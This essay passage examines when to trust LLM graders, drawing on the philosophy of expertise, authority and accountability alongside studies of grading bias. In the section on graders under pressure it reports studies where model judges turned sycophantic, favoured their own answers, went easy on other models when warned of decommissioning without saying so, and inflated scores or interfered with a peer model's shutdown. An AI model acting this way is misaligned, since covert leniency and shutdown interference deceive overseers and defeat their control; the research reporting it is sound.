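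Competence belongs in a list about character because, as Hardwig points out, learning a field and keeping up with it take self-discipline and persistence. Self-assessment is also partly a moral matter. Rolin (2024), in *Earning epistemic trustworthiness*, describes it as being honest with oneself about what one knows, and warns that overconfident experts are more likely to make bold statements without adequate grounds.

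Rolin also reports an argument by the philosopher Torsten Wilholt that trust extends to how an expert handles the risk of being wrong. Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so the expert has to decide how much uncertainty to accept, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. An examiner who wavers between the top band and the one below might deny a good candidate a university place or give it to a weaker candidate, and learning more about 1914 won't help her decide which mistake is worse.

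Hardwig and Rolin both argue that incentives can't fully replace an expert's good character. If they could, a layperson would only need to know that the institution catches and punishes cheats, because even a selfish expert would then have reason to behave. Hardwig replied that there are no "people-proof" institutions. Rolin agrees, partly because dishonesty is hard to detect. For example, an exam board will notice an examiner who gives every script 29, but may not notice one who skims and gives nearly everybody about 18. Rolin also cites Karen Frost-Arnold's argument that close monitoring can backfire, because some people take it as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations.

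### What effort adds to a track record

Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, imagine a coffee taster who claims she can judge a cup's extraction yield, which is the share of the ground coffee that has dissolved into the drink. Anyone with scales and a refractometer, an instrument that measures dissolved solids, can check her:

extraction yield = weight of brewed coffee × share of dissolved solids ÷ weight of ground coffee

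If 18 grams of ground coffee make a 36-gram drink that is 10% dissolved solids, the yield is 20%. A long series of correct answers would be evidence that the taster is skilled, but her own claim to be skilled is not. Wallbank and Reisner find it puzzling that someone who has already given those results their proper weight seems to gain no further reason to believe the taster by also trusting her.

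This seems right as long as the next cup is like the ones in the test. But suppose the taster has a cold, or gets a bean she has never tried. If she is trying to be accurate, she will take more care, ask for a second cup or admit that she can't tell. Her score on the earlier cups doesn't show whether she would do any of this.

Two judges with identical records can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose Ruth and Tom each mark 100 essays and put ten of them in the wrong band. Ruth flags 15 of her essays as doubtful, including eight of the ten she got wrong, so only two of the other 85, or about 2%, are wrong. Tom flags nothing, so a school that accepts his marks will be wrong 10% of the time. Ruth's flags help only because they tend to fall on the essays she marked wrongly. If she had flagged 15 at random, she would have caught one or two mistakes by luck, and the error rate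 on the rest would still be about 10%.

### How often people fall short

Goldman's fourth kind of evidence, about interests and biases, bears directly on whether an expert is trying to be accurate, because an expert with a stake in the answer may have another aim. He cites *Evaluation of Conflict of Interest in Economic Analyses of New Drugs Used in Oncology* (Friedberg et al., 1999), which found that 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors. The companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, which would explain part of the gap.

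Murrie and colleagues (2013) ruled out that sort of explanation in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to think they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. There is no reason to think they were lying, and they probably believed they were being objective.

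A novice can often find out who pays an expert, so this kind of evidence is unusually practical. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot, for instance when researchers exaggerate their results because they all compete for funding. Training may also do little to prevent ordinary lapses of reasoning. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

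A grader with no stake in the result can still be tired or in a hurry. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Wang, Pei and Li, 2024) examines grading in a system that lists students' work alphabetically unless the grader changes the order. When graders worked alphabetically, students with surnames from A to E got about 0.3 points out of 100 more than under random order, and students at the end of the alphabet got about 0.3 points less. The pattern reversed when graders worked from Z to A, so the bias seems to depend on position, not on the names. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. The gap is tiny, but because the default order is alphabetical, the same students could lose points on every assignment.

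Some people don't do the work themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, measures such as asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste roughly halved the rate.

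Peer reviewers, who judge rather than summarise, have also used language models to do some of their work. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher roughly where one would expect reviewers to cut corners: in reviews submitted close to the deadline, in those whose writers reported low confidence, and among reviewers who were less likely to respond to rebuttals.

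The practice seems to have grown. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (*Nature*, 2025) reported that Pangram Labs had classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews for a 2026 conference as entirely machine-written. Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits when people worry about the problem.

When a reviewer pastes in a model's verdict, the paper's authors wrongly assume that a specialist read their work and thought about it, even if the verdict happens to be good. The practice also undermines research on LLM graders, because an exam board that pays people to check its grader's marks may end up comparing one language model with another.

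### The argument from caring

These people failed to try, but they could have tried. A critic of LLM graders might argue that a machine can't even do that:

1. Accepting a verdict one can't check means assuming that the judge was trying to get it right.
2. Trying to get something right requires caring whether it is right.
3. Language models don't care about anything.

If all this is true, nobody should accept a language model's verdict without checking it.

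Accepting a verdict does not always require assuming that the judge is trying to be accurate. People accept thermometer readings, and Dawes's admissions formula predicted better than the committee did, though neither a thermometer nor a formula tries to be accurate. But later outcomes supported the formula's predictions. Essay marks have no such outcomes, and a grader's agreement with other markers is weaker evidence. The assumption of effort therefore matters more for essay marks than for thermometer readings.

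Dormandy's *Intellectual Humility and Epistemic Trust* gives some support to the link between trying and caring. On her account, a trustworthy person must be competent and willing to do their reasonable best. Intellectual humility helps with both, because it involves caring about knowledge and judging one's own strengths and weaknesses accurately. A humble examiner may also want a promotion, but that can't be her only or main aim. Someone who cares only about promotion has little reason to look for mistakes that nobody else will notice.

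Other philosophers require less of the person trusted. Wallbank and Reisner imagine a sexist boss who fears a backlash and so has promised himself that he will treat his female staff as well as the men. They think someone who believes he keeps such promises can trust him to do so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Katherine Hawley held that trust requires the person trusted to have a commitment, whatever their motives. An examiner who finds history dull but has agreed to mark carefully, and who keeps her agreements, might do as well as an enthusiast. But she still cares about keeping her word, so her case doesn't show that a judge can do without caring altogether.

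Kappel calls a source trustworthy if it is competent and sincere, and holds that people can gain knowledge by trusting such a source if they are selective and stay alert to signs that it is unreliable. He compares this to the way people rely on their senses and memory. A reliable memory gives people knowledge even though memory has no concern for the truth. On this view, a stable disposition to track the truth would be as good a ground for trust as caring about it. The sincerity condition is hard to apply to machines because Kappel defines sincerity as honestly reporting one's beliefs. The closest equivalent in an LLM grader might be giving a reason and a confidence level that match whatever produced the mark.

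This is a good reply, but it can be hard to tell which disposition a model has. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets, asked whether each outlet was reliable, and compared the answers with ratings by the staff of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, which looks like a disposition to recognise bad journalism.

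The models did worse on the reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini called a third of them unreliable, and all three models made this mistake substantially more often when the outlet leaned right. When asked which words on the page had mattered, the models often listed politically charged terms such as "deep state" for outlets they had rated unreliable. A judge that reacts to heated political language will identify many bad sites, but it will also rate a careful newspaper as unreliable for covering heated politics.

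The comparison put the models, which are now old, at a disadvantage. NewsGuard's staff consider matters such as how an outlet corrects its errors, which a homepage may not show. The models also had no definition of reliability to work from. A person trying to be accurate might have said that a homepage wasn't enough to judge by, although the researchers had asked for one of two labels.

A judge who cares about the truth would look for better evidence when the usual signs are misleading. A disposition can replace that motive only if it still produces correct verdicts in those cases. A high score on ordinary cases, where the usual signs are reliable, doesn't show that it will.

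The claim that machines don't care goes back to the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that computers "don't give a damn". According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he thought computers have no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish, so they can't feel shame or embarrassment. Some of what people say makes sense only to a listener who can feel these things. He concluded that understanding language can't be separated from feeling.

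In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland contrasted his point with John Searle's. Searle argued that the language programs of the time wouldn't have understood anything even if they had worked beautifully. Haugeland was trying to explain why they had failed. His explanation can therefore be tested against evidence, and it looks weaker now that language models can translate an embarrassing story and explain what is embarrassing about it. Perhaps caring isn't necessary for this, or perhaps the models have something that serves the same function. Their success doesn't show that they care about anything, and it doesn't affect Searle's argument.

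### What an LLM grader has instead of caring

The closest thing an LLM grader has to an aim is its training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to increase. Early in training, this is usually success at predicting the next token. Later it may be approval from human raters, or answers that a program can confirm as correct. Developers can also train a model to reproduce examiners' marks, as in the computer vision exam. None of these objectives is the same as giving each essay the mark it deserves, and two of them may reward an answer that merely looks right.

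Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common ways of scoring models discourage them from admitting doubt. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The researchers suggest choosing a confidence level *t* and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right would then expect to score:

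*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions show what ordinary scoring hides.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right when it answered |
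|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

o4-mini would rank first by number of right answers. But the other model is the better source for someone who can't check the answers, because it makes about a third as many mistakes.

Designers can build this kind of restraint into a grader. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi had a model simulate several human annotators and treated agreement among the simulated annotators as a measure of confidence. They used a sample of human verdicts to set a confidence cut-off, below which the system passed the case to a stronger model or gave no verdict. On a set of chatbot answers where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system exceeded that level while judging nearly 80% of the cases. The target was still agreement with people, so the system could give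 a biased verdict with high confidence if people shared the bias.

An exam board could ask the grader for a confidence figure with every mark and then check, as with Ruth, whether senior examiners change the low-confidence marks more often than the others. If they don't, the confidence figures are no better than random selection for deciding which marks to review.

Many recent models also write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, which can look like effort, but they may not write the most on the cases that need it most. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) found that models wrote more as puzzles got harder, up to a point, but wrote less on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more. Critics pointed out that some of these puzzles had no solution, and newer models may behave differently.

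Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will admit doubt more often either. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench*, using questions that had no known answer or left out necessary information. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer.

### Graders under pressure

Another way to test whether a judge is disposed to track the truth is to change something that shouldn't affect its verdict. Earlier work can influence an LLM grader, for instance, even though it doesn't get tired. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the grades Grok 4.1 Fast gave 50 reports by graduate students when it graded them separately and when it graded them in one long conversation that included its previous grading. The history shifted the grades significantly. On a scale where 1 is perfect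 consistency, the consistency between the separate and continuous gradings was only .37 or .51, depending on the order of the reports, while repeated separate gradings of a larger set scored at least .67.

Zhou and colleagues also checked how many of the reports with low human grades ended up in the model's bottom fifth. Separate grading put 42% of them there, compared with 33% or 25% for continuous grading. With so few reports, the difference is probably only one or two reports, but starting a new conversation for each script is an easy way to keep earlier scripts from influencing the grade, which human examiners can't do as easily.

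Complaints are another kind of pressure. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, mostly for the better, but in 15% of all cases they changed to a wrong answer. A judge who never changed her mind would be no better, so the useful figure is how often a model gives in to a bad objection.

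In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this on models acting as judges. They presented the same two conflicting answers either together, for the model to choose between, or in a conversation where the model had already given one answer and a user replied with the other. Models were more likely to accept the user's answer in the conversation, and detailed reasoning made them easier to persuade even when its conclusion was wrong. If the candidate could appeal by chatting to the LLM grader, a confident complaint might earn her marks that the same argument would not have earned in the essay. The board could avoid this by giving a fresh copy of the grader both sides of the dispute at once.

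A model's interests are harder to define than a drug company's, but some models in the merchant-risk study preferred their own writing, and that preference works in a similar way. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines self-preference in mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Much of the stronger models' preference for themselves was justified, because their answers were better. But when a stronger model had got a question wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its own wrong answer. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem, which supports treating reasoning as a partial substitute for care.

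Models also seem to favour machine-written text in general. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products based on two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a language model. GPT-4 chose the product with the machine-written description 89% of the time, while a small group of human judges chose it 36% of the time. Some machine-written descriptions may have been better, but that wouldn't explain why people chose those products so much less often than GPT-4 did.

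*Context Over Content* (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 chatbot responses, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, with and without a warning that low scores would lead to the chatbot's retraining or decommissioning. Over 18,240 judgements, the judges were more lenient when the prompt included the warning. In the worst case, the share of responses they classed as unsafe fell by 9.8 percentage points, which meant missing about 30% of the unsafe responses they would otherwise have caught. When a judge wrote out its reasoning, it never mentioned the warning.

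Wilholt's argument suggests a partial defence, since a responsible judge may demand more evidence when a mistake would be serious. But missing a harmful response is also a serious mistake, and the warning did not make the responses safer. An examiner who raised a mark because of its consequences, and then wrote a comment only about the quality of the argument, would fail Hardwig's test of honesty.

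*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes more drastic behaviour in a simulated workplace, where a model had to assess another model that would be shut down if its score was too low. Some models inflated the score, and in other tasks some interfered with the shutdown itself. The researchers designed these artificial situations to bring out such behaviour, so the results are little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary grading.

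An exam board has no reason to mention consequences in its prompt, but a candidate can mention them in her essay, for example by writing that she will lose her university place if she gets fewer than 20 marks. That might make a human examiner more lenient. It might also sway an LLM grader, although the experiments with warnings concerned chatbots, not students.

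## Whether a reliable system deserves the deference given to an expert

Suppose an LLM grader ignored pleas and warnings and kept its marks when the objections were bad, and senior examiners found reason to change only a few of its marks in a hundred. Should the examiner, who has read the essay and given it 18, replace her mark with the grader's 25? People often defer to experts this way, as when a junior doctor gives up her own diagnosis because a consultant disagrees. Philosophers dispute whether accuracy alone can justify deferring to a machine in the same way, and how far anyone should defer even to a judge who has earned it.

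### Experts and authorities

Deferring to a judge means adopting a verdict because that judge gave it. Philosophers call someone who merits this deference an epistemic authority, meaning an authority on what to believe. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) distinguishes authority from expertise. An expert must know more about a field than most people in the community, while authority depends on who is deferring. A sixth-former who has studied 1914 can be an authority for her little brother without being an expert, and a professor is not an authority for an equally knowledgeable colleague.

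*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also rely on experts without taking anything on their authority. The candidate's mother does this if the examiner's comment leads her to check page three and she sees for herself that it contradicts page one.

Lange adopts a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Roughly, A is an authority for S in some field, at some time, if three things hold:

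1. A is in a substantially better position than S to reach a goal that S has, such as true beliefs about the field.
2. This makes A able to help S reach the goal, and A is prepared to help.
3. S believes, correctly, that A can and will help.

None of this requires A to have beliefs. Lange also cites Rico Hauswald, who says an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. On functional accounts like his, an accurate LLM grader could be an "artificial epistemic authority" for anyone it outperforms. Goldman requires more of an expert, who must hold true beliefs and have the skill to reach new ones. Lange counts Goldman among those who think an authority must also be able to communicate reasons.

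Lange argues that some AI systems so plainly serve as authorities already that we should reject any definition that excludes them. But a pocket calculator is also better placed than most people to do long division, and few would call it an authority. One could equally conclude that the functional definition describes a good instrument rather than an authority.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate its predictions, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they hold that AI can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. But a person who uses a system well can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert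 and an authority. An examiner who knew which essays the LLM grader tended to misjudge, and intervened on those, might form such a hybrid with it.

Someone who only wants the right mark still has a reason to care about understanding, because it affects what to expect from an unusual case. An examiner who understands what makes an argument sustained can probably recognise one in an essay written as a dialogue. But the board could test the automated grader on fifty dialogues, and if it did well, its lack of understanding would matter much less to them.

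### Is a machine opaque in the way an expert is?

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues for treating AI like an expert. The argument begins, as Hardwig's does, with patients who reasonably defer to specialists whose reasoning they can't follow. If we accept opaque reasoning from doctors and engineers, we may be able to accept it from AI too. Ross thinks people demand transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so other evidence of trustworthiness could take its place.

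However, while a doctor's reasoning is opaque to the patient, the patient relies on a profession whose members can follow one another's reasoning, check it and object. Koskinen stresses in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that with many AI systems, nobody can fully grasp how the computation reached its result. Ross acknowledges that even the engineers may not know what role each piece of data played, and that a model may discriminate by race through combinations such as a person's postcode and university. An exam board can test an LLM grader's marks, but it can't check the reasoning behind them in the way doctors check each other's.

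According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the philosopher Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026) argues against the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" to outsiders and so deserve the same blind trust. Boisseau is right that shared opacity isn't enough to justify equal trust, since a fortune-teller is opaque too. Patients have a reason to defer to doctors because doctors have training, records and colleagues.

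Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They reject Boisseau's objections and suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, both a scientific instrument and an expert. Their clarification helps because it lets someone deny that the LLM grader is an expert and still ask when to accept its marks. But it also makes the conclusion more modest, since showing that AI *could* be an authority doesn't establish whether this grader is one for the examiner.

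Most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present-day AI probably lacks. Some philosophers revise the definitions to fit AI. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would avoid the dispute by keeping the definitions and treating the AI *as if* it were a human testifier, much as scientists use one thing as a model to reason about another. The examiner could then ask about the grader what she would ask about a new colleague, such as what it has marked before. The comparison can mislead where the AI differs from a person, for instance because a software update can change it overnight.

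Some writers think performance can't settle these questions. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a generative system has nowhere inside it where claims can be tested, withdrawn or defended, even when its answers are correct. On this view, such systems become more dangerous as they improve, because plausible text increasingly replaces evaluation. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that nothing can be an epistemic authority if it can't take responsibility or be held accountable.

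These objections may be good reasons not to call the grader an authority, but they don't show that the examiner would mark more accurately by ignoring it. To judge that, she needs to know how often she and the grader are each right.

### The argument for replacing one's own reasons

The boldest answer to how far one should defer is "completely". The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons for or against a claim, and not just add to them. As *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains, she took the idea from Joseph Raz's pre-emption thesis. Lange calls the version for machines AI Preemptionism. The main support for it is the track-record argument, which one can set out like this:

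1. The authority is right more often than the user on questions of this kind.
2. The user wants to be right as often as possible.
3. If she weighs her own reasons alongside the verdict, she will sometimes reject it.
4. When she rejects it, she will be wrong more often than right.
5. So she should put her own reasons aside and accept the verdict.

To see how strong this argument is, suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person answers them correctly 70% of the time. Before either answers, yes and no are equally likely. Their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. On 100 questions, we would expect:

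| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

The system and the person disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of them. If the person knows only that the system disagrees with her, the odds that the system is right are 27 to 7, a probability of about 79%. Multiplying the odds gives the same result. The system's verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of its answer, and the person's opposing verdict multiplies those odds by 3/7, so 9/1 × 3/7 = 27/7.

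To justify overruling the system, the person needs further evidence that is more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as likely if she is right as if the system is. Independent agreement from one colleague as good as she is isn't enough, because it is only 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely if she is right. Agreement from two such colleagues would be enough, since it is 49/9, or about 5.4, times as likely.

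The odds favour the system even if the errors aren't independent. If *b* is the number of questions out of 100 that the person and the system both get wrong, the odds that the system is right when they disagree are (30 − *b*) to (10 − *b*). That is 3 to 1 with no shared errors and 22 to 2 with eight. Shared errors make the system a safer choice in a disagreement because they leave fewer cases where the person is right and the system is wrong. They also make agreement less reassuring. With eight shared errors, the two are right on only 68 of the 76 questions where they agree.

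The argument goes wrong at the step from the average disagreement to every disagreement. The table below compares several policies.

| What the person does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 80 |
| Always accepts the system's answer | 90 |
| Overrules it on the 25 questions where she feels surest, and is right on 24 of them | 91.5 |
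| Does the same, but is right on only 20 of the 25 | 87.5 |

Tossing a coin is the sort of half-measure that the track-record argument counts against, and it gives ten fewer right answers. Someone who weighs the evidence properly would instead accept the system's answer unless she had evidence strong enough to outweigh odds of 27 to 7, and she could then do slightly better than the system alone. The last two rows show how much depends on whether she can recognise the cases where she has such evidence. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to skill, so the last row is a serious possibility.

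Defenders of replacement could therefore fall back on a practical claim, that people are so bad at spotting exceptions that they should never try. This is less plausible for an experienced examiner than for someone whose own judgment is unreliable. If the mother were right 55% of the time, her disagreement would lower the odds that the system is right only from 9 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so weighing her opinion would almost never change the answer.

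### Objections beyond accuracy

Critics also oppose replacement for reasons not listed in the table. Lange describes three objections philosophers have raised about human authorities and argues that each is more serious for AI.

Authorities can miss reasons that a non-expert has. A patient may know, for instance, that she stopped taking her tablets a week ago, while her doctor assumes she still takes them. Lange worries that a system's impressive record will lead users to assume it already takes into account whatever they know. The psychological evidence is mixed, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people gave up on an algorithm after seeing it err. But a user who rarely sees errors because she can't check the answers may well make the assumption Lange describes.

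Replacement can also keep people deferring to bad authorities. Jennifer Lackey, whom Lange cites, objects that members of a corrupt community would have no way to reassess the authorities they have learned to trust. If a client of the astrology institute drops her own reasons whenever an astrologer speaks, she loses reasons that might have led her to realize that astrology doesn't work. Zagzebski's defenders can rightly reply that nobody should defer to astrologers because they aren't reliable, but this doesn't help the client, who thinks they are.

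Lange adds that AI gives fewer signs of failure than people do, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. This claim is too strong for graders that can attach confidence levels or decline to judge, but it fits better when a model writes with the same assurance whether or not it is right.

The last objection is that being right isn't the only goal. Someone who replaces her own reasons with a bare verdict may end up with a true belief that she can't explain or build on. Lange's example is a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the case mattered and then stops thinking about the case herself. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, go further and argue that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts, even though such systems are often very accurate. How much this matters depends on what the verdict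 is for. A patient with a suspected stroke mostly wants the right diagnosis, but a candidate who wants to write a better essay next year needs to know why she got a mark of 25.

### Lange's alternative

Lange proposes that a user treat a system's output as one reason alongside her own, and give it a great deal of weight if the system has a well-established advantage. She defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds. The table applies these conditions to the essay.

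| Condition | What the examiner might find |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the field where people have validated the system | The board tested the grader on typed essays, and this one is a scan of untidy handwriting |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated error | The grader has been overrating long essays, and this one is unusually long |
| A comparably reliable authority, human or machine, disagrees | A senior examiner who hasn't seen the other marks gives the essay 19 |
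| The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider | Page four, which the upload left out, contradicts the first three pages |

The two views are closer than their names suggest. Zagzebski's defenders can accept that a question may lie outside the system's field, or that the system may be biased, because in either case the claim that it is more accurate than the user no longer holds. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly treats a technology as a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and can't do.

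The views have different implications when authorities disagree. Suppose two systems that are each right 90% of the time give opposite answers, and their errors are independent. Their verdicts cancel out, so someone who has discarded her own reasons has no basis for choosing between them. If she has kept her reasons and is right 70% of the time using them, the odds are 7 to 3 that the answer she favors is correct.

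They also differ over new evidence. Lange says that the user should withhold or revisit deference when she has reasons that the system plausibly missed, but he doesn't say how strong those reasons must be. In the worked example, they must be more than 3.9 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Without a threshold like this, a user could overrule a good system whenever she noticed a small detail that it might have overlooked. For example, an admissions tutor who thinks every applicant is special could do so several times a day.

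Lange expects his view to slow the loss of skill among experts who use AI, because they have to stay alert for reasons to withhold deference. He also thinks it justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy, even without moral reasons. Both claims depend on how people work in practice. An examiner who sees the grader's 25 before she opens the essay is likely to be influenced by it, which makes her less able to catch the grader's errors and gives her little practice in judging for herself. If she marks the essay before seeing the grader's mark, she keeps her practice and the independence that makes her opinion informative.

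He concedes that few current systems will meet his standard, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when a condition applies. Narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have undergone rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results.

### The examiner and the LLM grader

Suppose the top band starts at 25, so the examiner and the grader disagree about whether the essay belongs in it. Suppose also that the examiner is right about such questions 70% of the time and the grader 90%. If the examiner accepts that the grader is an authority for her, then on the replacement view she should put her reading of the essay aside and enter the top band.

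On Lange's view, she first checks the four conditions. If none applies, she enters the same band, but with less confidence, because her own reading still counts. Even if she feels strongly that the argument isn't sustained, this gives her no further reason to overrule the grader, because the odds of 27 to 7 already include that judgement, which is right 70% of the time. The missing page could give her a reason. If the grader is no better than a coin toss on incomplete essays, its verdict drops out of the calculation, and the odds become 7 to 3 in her favour.

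The result could also reverse if top-band essays are rare. The 27 to 7 ratio is based on an essay being as likely to belong in the top band as not. If only 100 essays in 1,000 belong there, and the errors are still independent, the grader will put 90 essays in the top band that the examiner puts lower. Of these, 27 belong in the top band and 63 don't, so the examiner is more likely to be right, by 7 to 3, although the grader is still far more accurate overall. Both views should take account of this, because the grader's overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show that only half the essays it puts in the top band belong there.

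For an essay, the 90% can only measure agreement with other examiners. The examiner can use it to judge how likely a senior panel is to side with the grader, but not how likely the essay is to deserve the mark. That may be good enough for a board that has adopted the panel's verdict as its official standard. But the examiner has more reason to stand by her judgment than a doctor who disagrees with a well-tested diagnostic system, particularly if she can point to half a page of padding.

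A board that accepts Lange's view could record each of her overrides and the condition she relied on, as the university could record its admissions tutor's overrides. No later event will show which mark was right, so senior examiners would have to judge a sample of the essays without knowing the source of each mark.

The mother has less to weigh. If the examiner and the grader had agreed, she could reasonably have put her own opinion aside. But they disagree, and if the examiner is about as reliable as the grader, Lange's third condition applies and she shouldn't simply adopt the grader's 25. She again faces Goldman's problem of choosing between two experts. Her best course is probably to ask how the board settles such disagreements and whether it has checked that its method works. The law may also limit when the board can adopt a machine's grade.

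## How human experts are held accountable

The candidate's mother can complain about the examiner's mark of 18 even if she knows no history. If the exam board has to answer her, the examiner will have to explain the mark to somebody who can change it.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court. For an examiner, it might be an appeals panel that can correct the mark, send her for retraining or end her contract.

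A board that published each examiner's average mark would be transparent, but it wouldn't hold anyone to account, because nobody in particular would have to study the figures and no examiner would have to explain hers. A board that told its examiners to use the top band sparingly would be controlling them without asking them to explain their marks. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, since otherwise the examiner would only be supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen often can't punish anybody but still get mistakes corrected, and partly because forums often approve of what they find.

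Being accountable for a bad result also differs from causing it, deserving blame for it or having to pay for it. Suppose the scanner loses page four of an essay and the examiner marks the three pages she has. Her low mark causes the candidate to miss a university place, but she may not deserve any blame. She is still accountable, because the board can ask why she didn't notice that the essay stopped in mid-sentence, and it may accept her answer. The board could also correct the mark without being legally liable, which would mean having to pay compensation or a penalty. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says the tasks of accountability include establishing the facts and assigning causality and responsibility. So the board doesn't need to know who was at fault before it starts asking questions.

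Accountability serves three purposes. It gives the expert a reason to take care, because she may have to defend her verdict. It gives the person affected a remedy, such as a corrected mark. And it lets the institution learn, for instance when forty successful appeals all concern the same line of the rubric. These purposes can conflict, since an examiner who fears losing her contract has a reason to hide mistakes the board could learn from.

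It can also be hard to tell who should give the explanation. A chief examiner writes the rubric, an examiner applies it, a clerk adds up the marks and a committee decides which totals earn which grade. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member, or each person for their own contribution. He thinks the last is the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to find out who did what. In practice, the candidate usually deals with the board, which then deals with the examiner.

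### Whether accountability improves judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that having to answer for a judgement only sometimes makes people judge more carefully. Accountability was most likely to make people think self-critically if they learned about it before forming an opinion. It also helped if they didn't know their audience's views, and if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, cared about how people had reached their judgement and had a legitimate reason to ask.

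It matters when experts learn that they may have to justify a verdict, because people interpret evidence as they read it. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock gave participants the evidence from a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating material first. People who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence didn't remove the bias, presumably because they had already decided what it meant. Likewise, an examiner who marks an essay in June needs to know then that an appeal is possible, because hearing about one in August can't change how carefully she read it.

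Tetlock and Kim (1987) found that accountability could improve accuracy as well as effort. Their participants predicted how other people would answer a personality questionnaire. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to explain their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident.

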